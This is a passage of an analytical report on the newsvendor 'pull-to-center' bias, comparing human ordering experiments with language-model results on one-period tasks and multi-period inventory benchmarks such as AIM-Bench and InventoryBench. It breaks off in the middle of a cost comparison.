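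Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008), in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, built a learning model around the same tendency to chase past demand. The model's buyer gives too much weight to recent rounds, and may also give more weight to the profits from orders it placed than to the profits other orders would have earned. The model's predictions followed the pattern in their data. But the first order already showed the pull, which a reaction to past demand cannot explain. Schweitzer and Cachon also thought chasing was too weak to explain average orders that barely changed over 15 rounds.

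Chasing can still be expensive. In three of Rudi and Drake's four conditions, the swings from one order to the next cost more than the error in the average order. Among students who saw full demand, a typical student's orders had a standard deviation of about 250 units, compared with 400 for demand. Level and responsiveness are both calculated from averages, so neither measures these swings.

### Random error

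In 2008 Xuanming Su proposed that people might aim at the right order and simply make mistakes. In this model a better order is more likely, but no order is ruled out. The probability of choosing q is proportional to

e^(E[π(q)]/b),

where E[π(q)] is the expected profit from ordering q and b measures how error-prone the buyer is. With uniform demand, the orders follow a bell curve centred on the best one and cut off at the ends of the range. If the best order is 225 out of 300, there is far more room to err below it than above it, so the average slips towards the middle. Averaging an agent's repeated orders cancels errors that fall evenly on both sides of the best order, but it can't cancel these.

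The errors would have to be very large, though. For the high-margin order to average 177, individual orders would need a standard deviation of about 77 units, close to the 87 that comes from picking numbers from 1 to 300 at random. A buyer who made a fresh error each round would also almost never repeat an order, but Schweitzer and Cachon's students repeated orders most of the time.

Kremer, Minner and Van Wassenhove (2010), in *Do Random Errors Explain Newsvendor Behavior?*, tested the random-error explanation by presenting the same decision with and without the ordering context. Some subjects acted as retailers and chose among seven order quantities, from 100 to 700 units, using a table of the profit for each combination of order and demand. Others saw the same numbers presented as seven lotteries, labelled A to G, with no mention of stock. In the sample table from the instructions, the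 best choice is 200 units (lottery B), which pays €8.07 on average. Ordering the average demand of 400 units (lottery D) pays €7.00. If people only made random errors around the best payoff, the two groups should have chosen alike, but their choices differed. Kremer and colleagues concluded that people use strategies tied to the ordering context, such as anchoring on average demand or chasing demand.

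This conclusion may be too strong. Brokesova and colleagues point out that the sample was small, there were only seven options, and the retailers never learned the price and unit cost. A larger study by Katok, Stangl and Thonemann found no significant difference between an ordering version and a neutral one, although its subjects were taking a course in operations management.

Brokesova and colleagues recast the ordering task as a pricing game. A seller with a fixed stock sets a price, and a higher price earns more until it crosses a hidden threshold, after which a penalty grows with every extra dollar. Every price had the same possible profits, with the same probabilities, as the matching order quantity. Average prices were 52 and 41, compared with average orders of 54 and 43, and the differences were not significant. Nobody in the pricing game had stale stock or turned a customer away,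 so a dislike of waste or of stockouts, in the ordinary sense, isn't necessary for the pull to centre.

The story did change how people reacted from one round to the next. Only 19 of the 52 price setters followed the last threshold, while 30 of the 52 newsvendors followed the last demand. This partly reconciles the two studies, since chasing is one of the strategies Kremer and colleagues had in mind. Random error is still a reasonable part of the explanation, particularly as it also predicts equal averages in the two games. But I don't expect it to be the whole explanation when people so often repeat their choices.

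### Overconfidence and regret

A buyer who is too sure about demand will also order too near the middle. Suppose the buyer knows the average and the shape of the demand curve but imagines its spread to be smaller than it is by a share γ. The order is then

q = μ + (1 − γ)(q∗ − μ),

which is the anchoring formula with a different letter. Orders alone can't separate the two explanations, so the experimenter has to ask people what they believe. Yufei Ren and Rachel Croson did so in experiments they published in 2013, and found that people who were overprecise about demand also placed more biased orders.

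Overconfidence seems unlikely to fully explain the pull to centre when people know the demand distribution. For overconfidence alone to produce an order of 177, Schweitzer and Cachon's students would have had to believe that demand ran only from about 97 to 203. For the low-margin order of 134, the range would be narrower, about 118 to 182. But the students had seen the true, wider distribution in the program, and in the first three high-margin rounds demand was about 281, 260 and 13, by Davis and Flicker's reading of the original graph. Overconfidence is a much more plausible explanation in a shop, where the buyer doesn't know the true distribution.

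The remaining explanation is regret. After each round the buyer can see which order would have been perfect, and may dislike having been far from it. Schweitzer and Cachon proposed this dislike of "ex-post inventory error". If each unit ordered above or below demand hurts as much as losing e francs, the penalties for waste and for shortages both equal e, and responsiveness is p/(p + 2e). A responsiveness of 0.28 at a price of 12 francs requires an e of about 15 francs. It is difficult to believe that the students literally minded each surplus or missing wodget more than losing its sale price, on top of the money lost.

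The best support for the regret explanation is that students in Rudi and Drake's experiment who saw only their sales ordered less than the others. Because they couldn't see the sales they had missed, they may have regretted them less, while still regretting leftover stock. But they may also have begun to treat sales as demand, which would lower their orders too.

### Experience, reflection and attitudes to risk

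For a long time, practice seemed to do little to reduce the pull to centre. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok tried most of the obvious remedies in 2008, and Davis and Flicker list the results. The pull persisted over 100 rounds of play, when subjects had only three orders to choose from, and when they were told what every option had earned or could be expected to earn. It also persisted when subjects had to fix an order for ten periods at a time, which gave them a better sample of that order's results. Bostian and colleagues still found it after doubling the payoffs.

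People in these experiments do learn, but slowly. The trend that Brokesova and colleagues estimated for high-margin orders starts at about 50 and rises by 0.074 units a round. At that rate, it would take about 335 rounds to reach the best order of 75. Deck and co-authors later ran experiments in nearly continuous time, which allow far more practice than a normal session. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025) reports that enough experience greatly reduced the pull or even eliminated it, and that some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary task. Repeated feedback on the same order seemed to help more than the chance to try many different ones. This counts against the view that the pull to centre is a fixed preference, since people who learn that a choice lowers their profit will usually correct it if it was a mistake, but not if it reflects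 a preference.

Thinking harder has a less clear effect. Moritz, Hill and Donohue gave newsvendor tasks to experienced supply chain professionals and to people at a business school in *Individual differences in the newsvendor problem* (2013). They compared participants' orders with their cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. Brokesova and colleagues cite this work as evidence that more reflective people chase demand less. In their own data, people with higher reflection scores varied their choices less but weren't clearly less prone to chasing. In the last quarter of the low-margin task, each extra correct answer on the reflection test was associated with an order nearly 3 units higher, further from the best order of 25.

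Some experiments have found a link between people's attitudes to risk and their orders. In 2018, Becker-Peth, Thonemann and Gully found that individual risk preferences correlated significantly with orders among "informed" newsvendors, who know the expected profits. Brokesova and colleagues asked their subjects how much of a $100,000 lottery prize they would put into an asset that was equally likely to halve or double. At the high margin, people who would invest 10 percentage points more ordered about 2 units more, out of a maximum demand of 100. At the low margin there was no clear relation. Risk aversion should produce this difference between the margins. The analysis was exploratory and the groups had 26 people each, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that individuals can be risk-averse while the pull to centre dominates the group average.

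### What matched margins can separate

Schweitzer and Cachon mention a 1996 study by Marshall Fisher and Ananth Raman of managers at a fashion manufacturer, who consistently ordered less than a profit-maximising algorithm recommended. Fashion usually has high margins. The managers may have been cautious or may have stayed too close to average demand, and we can't tell which from orders for high-margin goods alone.

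An order of 177 for the standard high-margin product equally fits an agent that anchors with an α of 0.64 and one that dislikes each leftover unit as if it lost about 3.30 francs more. Their low-margin orders would differ, at about 123 for the anchoring agent and 59 for the other. But an agent's high- and low-margin orders together still don't distinguish anchoring from overconfidence or from an equal dislike of shortages and leftovers.

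Anchoring can also hide a preference. If the bakery's old model, which ordered 180 and 60, had moved only halfway from average demand towards those quantities, it would have ordered 165 and 105, for a level of −0.05 and a responsiveness of 0.4. An update that removed only the anchoring would change the orders to 180 and 60 and double the level to −0.10. Anyone tracking only the level would wrongly conclude that the model's aversion to leftovers had doubled. The accompanying rise in responsiveness, from 0.4 to 0.8, would indicate that something other than the preference had changed.

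In a third task, with a unit cost of 6 francs, the critical fractile is one half and the best order is average demand, 150. Anchoring on the mean, chasing, random error, overconfidence and even-handed regret all predict an average order of 150 too, so a consistent departure must have another cause. This makes the task a useful test, although Rudi and Drake call it trivial and it is trivial as a decision problem. An agent that treated each leftover unit as an extra loss of 3 francs would order 120, or 135 if it also moved only halfway from average demand to that order. Anchoring would therefore make the preference look weaker without changing its direction.

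## What language models order in the one-period problem

Researchers have given language models the ordering task that Schweitzer and Cachon gave their students. In 2023 Jingjie Su, Yan Lang and Kay-Yut Chen posted *Can AI solve newsvendor problem without making biased decisions?*, which Zhao and colleagues cite as an early test of GPT-4. The most detailed account is the December 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, its faster successor GPT-4o, and LLaMA-8B, a small model they ran on their own machine.

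Liu and colleagues gave the model the same "wodget" task at both standard margins, told it to maximise profit, and asked it to explain its reasoning. After each round they showed it the actual demand and the profit it had made. Each run had 15 rounds at a given margin, and they repeated every condition ten times with new demand sequences, switching which margin came first. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.0 so that orders could vary.

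### Orders without the formula

In the baseline experiment, the models had to work out the best order themselves. The table gives their mean orders when demand was uniform between 1 and 300. Liu and colleagues published only the mean orders, and the other three columns are calculated from them here.

| Who ordered | High-margin order | Low-margin order | Level | Responsiveness | Expected low-margin profit per round |
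|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimiser | 225 | 75 | 0 | 1 | 114 francs |
| Schweitzer and Cachon's students | 177 | 134 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 45 francs |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −85 francs |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −60 francs |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −24 francs |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models replicated the human pull to centre and sometimes amplified it. The models did err in the same direction as the students, but when the margin fell, the students ordered 43 fewer units, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered 7 fewer and LLaMA-8B ordered 11 more. At a unit cost of 9 francs, any order above 151 loses money on average, so all three models would have done better on the low-margin product by ordering nothing.

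It is much more likely that GPT-4 barely used the costs than that its level of 0.10 reflects a preference for surplus over shortage. Its high-margin order would be right if a missed sale cost 1.55 times as much as a leftover, and its low-margin order if it cost 1.40 times as much. The true ratio was 3 for the high-margin product and one third for the low-margin one. A preference could explain both orders only if GPT-4 privately added about 144 francs to the cost of each missed sale and about 95 francs to the cost of each leftover, for a product that sells for 12 francs.

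Orders under other demand distributions support the same conclusion. When demand followed a bell curve with a mean of 150.5 and a standard deviation of about 50, the best orders were 184 for the high-margin product and 117 for the low-margin one. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176, nearly the same quantities as under uniform demand. Its high-margin order was almost perfect because the best order had moved towards it. A buyer with fixed private costs would cover demand with the same probability under either distribution, but GPT-4's implied fractiles rose from 0.61 and 0.58 under uniform demand to 0.73 and 0.69 under the bell curve, which doubled its level to 0.21. GPT-4o did a little better with the bell curve, ordering 170 and 158, for a level of 0.10 and a responsiveness of 0.18.

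The third distribution was skewed, with a long tail of high demand. The results are hard to interpret because the prompt gave the average and the range but not the spread, so a model could not calculate the best orders of 165 and 135 from the description. GPT-4o still came close, with 166 and 139, while GPT-4 ordered 168 and 164. Across all three distributions and both margins, GPT-4's average order stayed between 164 and 182, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225.

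The models' written reasons also conflicted with the incentives. They stressed the danger of excess stock for the high-margin product and possible lost sales for the low-margin one. "Balance" was a dominant theme. After a day of high demand, GPT-4o once ordered 230 of the low-margin product and described this as balancing profit against inventory risk. Some answers contained the correct quantity but then argued for a different one.

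Fifteen rounds of feedback didn't help much. Under uniform demand, GPT-4's error on the low-margin product grew by about 0.8 units a round. Which product came first mattered more, at least for GPT-4o. Its adjustment scores imply that it ordered an average of about 179 units of the low-margin product when the high-margin rounds came first, but about 158 when the low-margin rounds did. Combined with the corresponding high-margin orders, these averages give levels of about 0.10 and 0.05. Changing the sequence therefore moved GPT-4o's level half as much as the bakery's change of model did.

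### Orders with the formula

Liu and colleagues then gave the models the formula for the best order, including the version for uniform demand. They print the resulting orders for one experiment, in which they also added 900 to demand. The model's mean orders can be converted in the same way once the 900 is subtracted.

| Model | High-margin order (best: 1,125) | Low-margin order (best: 975) | Level | Responsiveness |
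|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,002 | 1,001 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o went from almost ignoring the costs to responding to them perfectly, and GPT-4 made most of the same improvement. The higher demand in this "risk-neutral" setting rules out only an overall loss, so GPT-4 was right that there was still risk to manage. Liu and colleagues see no risk there, so they criticise GPT-4 for talking about "managing risk" and argue that any bias left cannot come from attitudes to risk.

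The improvement over the baseline could come from the formula or from the higher demand. An intermediate experiment had the formula and the original demand, but Liu and colleagues print only the trends in its errors, not the average orders. GPT-4o's trend was nearly zero, which means that its error stayed about the same size, not that it adopted the best order immediately, as they conclude. Its errors were just as flat in the baseline with bell-curve demand, where they stayed at 14 units for one product and 41 for the other. The formula is still the more natural explanation for the improvement, because adding a constant to demand doesn't help a model that ignores costs.

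LLaMA-8B's errors of 11 and 2.6 per cent look small only because 900 units were added to demand. Its orders covered demand with a probability of about 0.34 at both the high and low margins, where the right probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. Its high-margin error grew from 77 units without the formula to 123 with it. Liu and colleagues quote one answer in which LLaMA-8B used 0.25 as the high-margin fractile, instead of 0.75, and then wrongly multiplied it by average demand. A reader who did not check the working could mistake the resulting level of −0.16 for strong caution.

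The paper also quotes GPT-4 calculating 225 from the formula and then cutting the order to 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. This looks much more like a preference, because the model deliberately departed from its own calculation. The cut would lower expected profit by only about half a per cent. But the paper attributes the remark to the low-margin task, where the best order is 75, so either the label is wrong or GPT-4 used the wrong fractile. GPT-4's average orders with the formula don't suggest a general dislike of surplus either. They were 13 units too low at the high margin and 5 too high at the low margin, which is a mild pull to centre.

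These results don't support the paper's main conclusion, a "paradox of intelligence" in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 overthinks and the more efficient GPT-4o comes close to the optimum. With uniform demand and no formula, each model missed the best order by an average of 71 units across the two margins, and GPT-4o's advantage appeared only once it had the formula. GPT-4o's biases then essentially vanished, which undercuts the paper's argument that the biases come from the models' architecture because they persist when the formula is supplied. The comparison also can't show what part architecture played, because the three models differ in size, age and training.

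### Other models and other prompts

AIM-Bench (Zhao and colleagues, August 2025) tests five models on the newsvendor task over 20 rounds. Its anchoring factor, α, measures the pull towards average demand and is 0 for the best order and 1 for average demand. The results are for the high-margin product only. For comparison with the earlier examples, the last column gives the order that each α implies for the standard high-margin product, whose best order is 225.

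| Model | Anchoring factor α | Equivalent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No anchoring found | 225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 195 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70 and 0.74 | 172 and 170 |
| GPT-4o | 1 and 0.925 | 150 and 156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 122 |

GPT-4.1 did better than Schweitzer and Cachon's students, who had an α of 0.64 for this product. Zhao and colleagues list GPT-4.1 among the models that overcame the bias in their introduction, but among those with a substantial bias in their results. DeepSeek-V3's α above 1 means that it adjusted in the wrong direction, ordering less than the average demand for a high-margin product.

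Low-margin orders would distinguish anchoring from waste aversion, and without them it is too early to call all of this anchoring. A buyer who knew the formula but disliked each leftover unit as much as losing an extra 1.87 francs would also order 195, GPT-4.1's equivalent order. Explaining DeepSeek-V3's equivalent order this way would require a dislike worth about 10 extra francs per unit, which is less plausible but possible.

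Zhao and colleagues also worded the task in two ways, asking the model either to maximise expected profit or to minimise the shortfall from the profit it could have made by knowing demand in advance. The best order is the same in both cases, but prospect theory predicts more caution when people think about gains than when they think about losses. Ma, Zhang and Saunders had earlier found that GPT's attitude to risk reversed in this way when it chose between responses to a disease outbreak. Zhao and colleagues expected a similar effect on orders but found no evidence of one. Qwen's α, for example, was 0.70 with the profit wording and 0.74 with the shortfall wording, a difference of three units on the standard product.

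This is reasonable evidence against a simple framing effect in stock orders, but much weaker evidence that the models have a stable attitude to risk. GPT-4o ordered close to average demand under both wordings, and a model that starts from the average and hardly adjusts for costs may not adjust for risk either.

Zhao and colleagues also tried instructions meant to imitate slow, deliberate human thinking. These lowered Qwen's α from 0.70 to 0.255 with the profit wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 with the cost wording. On the standard product, that would raise its order from about 170 to 206. The costs and the stated goal stayed the same, so much of Qwen's original shortfall probably came from incomplete reasoning. An owner who compared only the orders before and after the change might instead conclude that Qwen had become more willing to take risks.

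The results on demand chasing conflict between the two studies. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand after 83 to 100 per cent of its largest misses under uniform demand, and GPT-4 after 86 to 93 per cent. The students had mostly kept their orders unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that their models chased demand less than people do, and often not at all.

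Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured chasing. Liu and colleagues counted moves towards and away from the last demand, which can exaggerate chasing, while Zhao and colleagues used the plain correlation, which doesn't. But random variation around a steady average can hardly produce a figure of 100 per cent, so at least some of the chasing in the first study must be real. The models' memory may also matter, because a model that sees only one day's demand may give it too much weight. The prompt template that Liu and colleagues print includes only the previous round and the running profit, whereas AIM-Bench gives its agents a memory of earlier observations and orders.

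In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They created 40 simulated buyers with each model and ran them for 30 rounds. All three models ordered close to the best quantity with little variation, which differs from the results described above. Repeated runs matched almost exactly, with correlations above 0.99, even at temperature 1.0. The paper shows the orders only in graphs, so an order level can't be calculated from them.

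For GPT-4o, this contradicts both of the other studies. One possible reason is that the printed prompt gave the price and unit cost afresh each round but no record of past demand. If that was the whole prompt, GPT-4o had no past demand to chase and could not carry anything over from earlier rounds. The prompt also mentioned a "known distribution" of demand without naming it. The only clue was that orders had to lie between 0 and 300. So GPT-4o either guessed that demand was uniform over that range or had more information than the printed prompt contains.

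Feng and colleagues also told the models to act as risk-seeking or risk-averse managers, and orders rose or fell accordingly. But they explicitly told the risk-seeking manager to over-order and the risk-averse one to under-order. The result therefore shows that the models follow a direct instruction about stock, but not that they connect an attitude to risk with an order quantity.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) made the widest comparison of models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. They ran eleven models through nine published experiments, including Schweitzer and Cachon's, and checked whether each model reproduced the human findings. Nine of the eleven ordered significantly too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. LLaMA 3B did not reproduce the human result for the low-margin product, and Qwen 14B did not reproduce it for the high-margin one.

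This is a lenient test of similarity to people. An agent that always ordered 150 would pass it, with a responsiveness of 0. So would one that ordered 220 and 80, with a responsiveness of 0.93, if its orders varied little enough for the differences to be significant. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the experiments, the models often matched the direction of a human effect but not the spread of human answers. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and switched off reasoning where it was optional. Those models could behave quite differently, given how much a reflective prompt helped Qwen.

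### Newer models and the textbook answer

No published test of the one-period problem seems to cover a model released in 2026. The models above are retired or ageing, so their orders shouldn't be used to predict what a current model would order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) offers the nearest recent evidence, although deliveries in its tests take time. It uses the share of periods that end with stock left over as a rough implied fractile. When the critical fractile rose from 0.50 to 0.95, that share rose only from 0.736 to 0.764 for a language model in full control of ordering, and from 0.470 to 0.597 for a conventional optimisation method.

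Newer models should have no trouble with the mathematics of F(q) = (p − c)/p. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol designed an ordering rule for a harder problem, in which deliveries arrive late and customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the item. The rule projects how much stock will remain just before the new order arrives, adjusts for the uncertainty in that projection, and orders up to a target, subject to a cap. The uncertainty adjustment made the rule cheaper than a comparable published policy in all 19 settings, by an average of 0.447 per cent.

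A model might recall the answers, 225 and 75, from its training data instead of calculating them. The name "wodgets", the prices and the range of demand in the prompt used by Liu and colleagues come from an experiment published in 2000, and the answers appear in many later papers. Changing the product, the prices and the distribution of demand would make recall much less likely.

If a model passes even then, with a level of 0 and a responsiveness of 1, the bakery's owner learns that any aversion it has to waste or shortages is too weak to override a prompt that states the costs and asks for maximum profit. A model like GPT-4o, which needed the formula, would give different results depending on whether the owner supplied it.

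But the formula takes the two costs as given, and the bakery's instructions don't include them. One model might add 3 francs to the cost of each missed sale for lost future business, and another might add 3 francs to the cost of each leftover for disposal. Both could use the same formula and do the arithmetic correctly, yet the first would order 240 of a high-margin sandwich and the second would order 180 of the same sandwich. The textbook task can't detect this difference because it supplies both costs.

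Newer models may differ more in such judgments than in the arithmetic. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from January 2026, compares several families of language models across versions and sizes. The advanced large models frequently gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models became more advanced or larger. If the same holds for ordering stock, a new model could give the textbook answer every time and still change the bakery's orders when it has to decide for itself what a lost customer is worth.

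## Agents that manage stock over many periods

Most goods can stay on the shelf until someone buys them, unlike sandwiches, which become waste at closing time. Ordering too much therefore costs only storage and tied-up money, and each order affects how much the shop needs to buy next time. Deliveries may also take weeks, so an agent has to keep track of what it has already ordered. A language model can go wrong in more ways here than in the one-period problem, and many of its errors look like an attitude to shortages or surplus.

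### Ordering up to a target

Suppose the bakery earns a margin of 4 francs on each bag of coffee and pays a holding cost of 1 franc for each bag still on the shelf at the end of the week. Customers who find no coffee go elsewhere. If deliveries arrive at once, the bakery should fill the shelf each week to the same target, B, known as the order-up-to level or base-stock level. One more bag earns the margin p if demand exceeds B. Otherwise it costs h to hold for the week, and the bakery orders one bag fewer next time. The best target therefore satisfies

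F(B) = p/(p + h).

This is the newsvendor formula with the margin as the underage cost and the holding cost as the overage cost. The critical fractile for the coffee is 4/5, or 0.8. If weekly demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, the target is 121 bags.

When delivery takes four weeks, the target has to cover five weeks of demand: the four weeks of waiting and the week in which the order arrives. The rule in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* multiplies the mean by 5 and the standard deviation by √5, since good and bad weeks partly cancel out. That gives a target of 547 bags. With delays the formula is only approximate, partly because customers who find the shelf empty during the wait don't use up any stock. The bakery subtracts both the stock on the shelf and the stock in transit, so with 130 bags on the shelf and 320 on the way it orders 97. An agent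 that ignored the stock in transit would order 417 and probably make the same mistake the following week, which would make it look very averse to running out.

Once the bakery has reached its target, each order replaces what it sold the week before. Matching orders to the last demand is a mistake in the newsvendor problem, but it is the right way to order coffee. The size of a typical order is therefore very weak evidence of how the agent weighs the costs. A shop with a target of 121 bags and one with a target of 141 both order about 100 a week, but the second keeps more on the shelf.

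### Reading a preference from stockouts

The bakery's owner could use the share of weeks that end with coffee on the shelf as a rough estimate of the implied fractile. This works well with immediate delivery and steady demand, because an agent with the best target then has coffee left over in 80 per cent of weeks.

With delivery delays, the share of weeks in which a shop doesn't run out is no longer a reliable measure of the agent's attitude to risk. A shop that opens with empty shelves and waits four weeks for its first delivery will run out in each of those weeks, whatever it orders, so its share over 50 weeks can't exceed 0.92. Lost deliveries and sudden jumps in demand lower the share further, and a collapse in demand raises it, even if the agent's preferences stay the same.

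The weeks also aren't independent. If the agent orders 300 bags too many, the surplus lasts about three weeks, so one mistake counts three times. And a week that ends with one spare bag counts the same as a week that ends with 300.

### Three models and a rule on InventoryBench

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* introduced InventoryBench, a benchmark with 1,320 test cases, in February 2026. In 720 cases, demand is artificial and may be steady, seasonal, trending or subject to sudden shifts. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 fashion products from H&M. The agent manages one product for about 50 periods. It is given the margin and the holding cost, and receives the full demand figures even when it has run out of stock. The margin is 1, 4 or 19 times the holding cost, which gives critical fractiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Deliveries are immediate, take four periods, or are unreliable. In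 the unreliable case, each order is equally likely to take one period, take two, take three or never arrive.

The study compared a conventional operations-research rule with Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. The rule calculates its target from past demand, as in the coffee example, and caps the size of each order. Each model worked in three ways: it chose the orders alone, it chose them after receiving the rule's recommendation, and it forecast demand and delivery times for the rule, which then set the orders. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over, and any loss counts as zero.

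*SabreAgent* (2026), a later attempt at the same benchmark, breaks down the published scores by delivery type. Its figures for the rule and for Gemini 3 Flash combine as follows.

| Who decided | Immediate delivery | Four-period delay | Unreliable delivery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Gemini alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Rule advised, Gemini ordered | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.538 |
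| Gemini forecast, rule ordered | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 | 0.501 |

Both combinations beat the rule alone and Gemini alone, but for different reasons. Gemini was good at detecting shifts in demand and could use background information, such as the fact that swimwear sells in spring. When deliveries were reliable, using Gemini's forecasts in the rule's calculations worked best. The rule failed when orders went missing, because it kept counting them as in transit. In one case, it recommended ordering nothing because 936 units were still listed as on their way. Gemini inferred that several shipments had never arrived, estimated the usable stock at 390 units and ordered 210 more.

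With a four-period delay, Gemini did clearly worse than the rule, which fits the paper's observation that language models can have trouble tracking stock in transit. Gemini also mistook noise for trends. After a demand of 145 in a steady series averaging about 100, it noted a possible lasting rise and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Actual demand was 115 and soon fell below 100.

Grok's results were similar to Gemini's. Grok scored 0.514 with the rule's advice, 0.493 when it forecast for the rule and about 0.46 alone. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.46 in all three roles, and the paper suggests that it tended to ignore the rule's advice.

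The study also measured how often each agent had stock left over at each critical fractile, and calls this share the implicit critical fractile.

| Who decided | Critical fractile 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Change from 0.50 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
| Gemini forecast, rule ordered | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Rule advised, Gemini ordered | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
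| Gemini alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 |
| Grok alone | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.581 | 0.037 |

Without the rule, Gemini barely responded when the cost of a missed sale rose from the same as that of a leftover to 19 times as much. Using the rule to place the final order restored much of the response for all three models, with changes of 0.105 for Gemini, 0.101 for Grok and 0.092 for GPT-5 Mini.

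Dividing these changes by 0.45, the change in the critical fractile, gives a responsiveness of 0.06 for Gemini and 0.28 for the rule. The rule uses the critical fractile correctly in every calculation, but delays, lost orders and shifts in demand make its figure no higher than that of Schweitzer and Cachon's students. The shares are useful for comparing agents on the same cases, but they shouldn't be compared with implied fractiles from the one-period problem.

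### A different lean or a different skill

The choice of model affected stockouts far more than the costs did. At every critical fractile, GPT-5 Mini's share of periods with stock left over was 0.18 to 0.21 below Gemini's. That gap is about seven times Gemini's entire response to the change in costs. A shop that switched from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini would run out much more often, even if its instructions and costs stayed the same.

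Part of this gap is due to skill. When deliveries were unreliable and demand was artificial, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.19 and Gemini 0.39. GPT-5 Mini did badly even at a critical fractile of 0.95, where leftover stock costs so little that only lost sales can hurt results much. It probably failed to replace orders that had gone missing.

The cases with steady demand and immediate delivery avoid this problem because no stock is ever in transit. Average demand in these cases is 100 units. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations. They give the expected score of an agent that always fills the shelf to 135 or 110 units and ignores the costs.

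| Critical fractile | Rule | Gemini alone | GPT-5 Mini alone | Fixed target of 135 | Fixed target of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.778 | 0.619 | 0.751 | 0.618 | 0.763 |
| 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.923 | 0.965 | 0.922 |

Gemini did much worse than GPT-5 Mini when leftovers were expensive and better when they were cheap. If Gemini were just less skilled, it should have done worse at all three cost ratios. The reversal suggests that Gemini kept more stock. Its scores are very close to those of an agent with a fixed target of 135, while GPT-5 Mini's are roughly those of an agent with a target of 110. Each score averages only eight cases, but the H&M products with immediate delivery show the same reversal. At a critical fractile of 0.50, Gemini scored 0.546 and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.659. At 0.95, Gemini scored 0.889 and GPT-5 Mini scored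 0.857.

The two models seem to favour different stock levels. In the bakery, where average demand for coffee is also 100, switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini might cut the usual buffer from about 35 bags to about 10. I would hesitate to call this a difference in how they value shortages and leftovers, because an agent that weighed those costs at all would hold less stock when leftovers became expensive. Gemini's behaviour looks more like a habit of keeping plenty in reserve.

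Overall scores would hide this lean because they average over the three critical fractiles. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* ranks agents by average score and breaks the results down by type of demand and delivery, but not by critical fractile. Submissions must include the agent's decisions, so one could calculate how much stock each new model keeps. The language-model results that *SabreAgent* used for comparison in September 2026 still came from the same three models, all older than the current generation.

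### More stock and more stockouts

AIM-Bench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, includes a task in which customers wait for goods that are out of stock. The shop pays a holding cost for each unit left over and a penalty for each unit it owes, and delivery times are random. The benchmark reports average stock as a multiple of average demand per period, the share of periods with a stockout, and average cost. (It calls the first of these the "turnover rate", although a high figure means that stock is moving slowly.)

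| Model | Stock relative to demand | Share of periods with a stockout | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.76 | 0.26 | 649 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.12 | 0.29 | 542 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 0.46 | 1,090 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.38 | 0.25 | 332 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.69 | 0.54 | 794 |

Qwen held four times as much stock as DeepSeek and ran out half as often. We would expect this from an agent that put more weight on avoiding shortages.

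GPT-4o held nearly twice as much stock as GPT-4.1 and still ran out nearly twice as often. GPT-4.1's results are better however a shop weighs surplus stock against stockouts, so the gap between the models must come at least partly from skill, not only from attitude to risk.

An agent with poor timing can easily order too much for some periods and too little for others. Suppose one shop ends every week with 200 bags of coffee, while another alternates between 400 bags and none. Both hold 200 on average, but the second runs out every other week. An agent that overreacts to a stockout by placing several large orders, which then arrive together, will produce this kind of pattern.

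GPT-4.1 also ran out slightly less often than Qwen while holding roughly a third as much stock, so most of Qwen's extra stock gave it no protection against shortages. Qwen may well have been more averse to running out, but its results can be explained without assuming this.

GPT-4.1 beat every model except DeepSeek on both measures. DeepSeek held less stock than GPT-4.1 but ran out more often, so which of the two did better depends on the costs. Let the cost of holding one period's average demand for one period be 1, and let a period with a stockout cost k. DeepSeek's results are better when

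1.69 + 0.54k < 2.38 + 0.25k,

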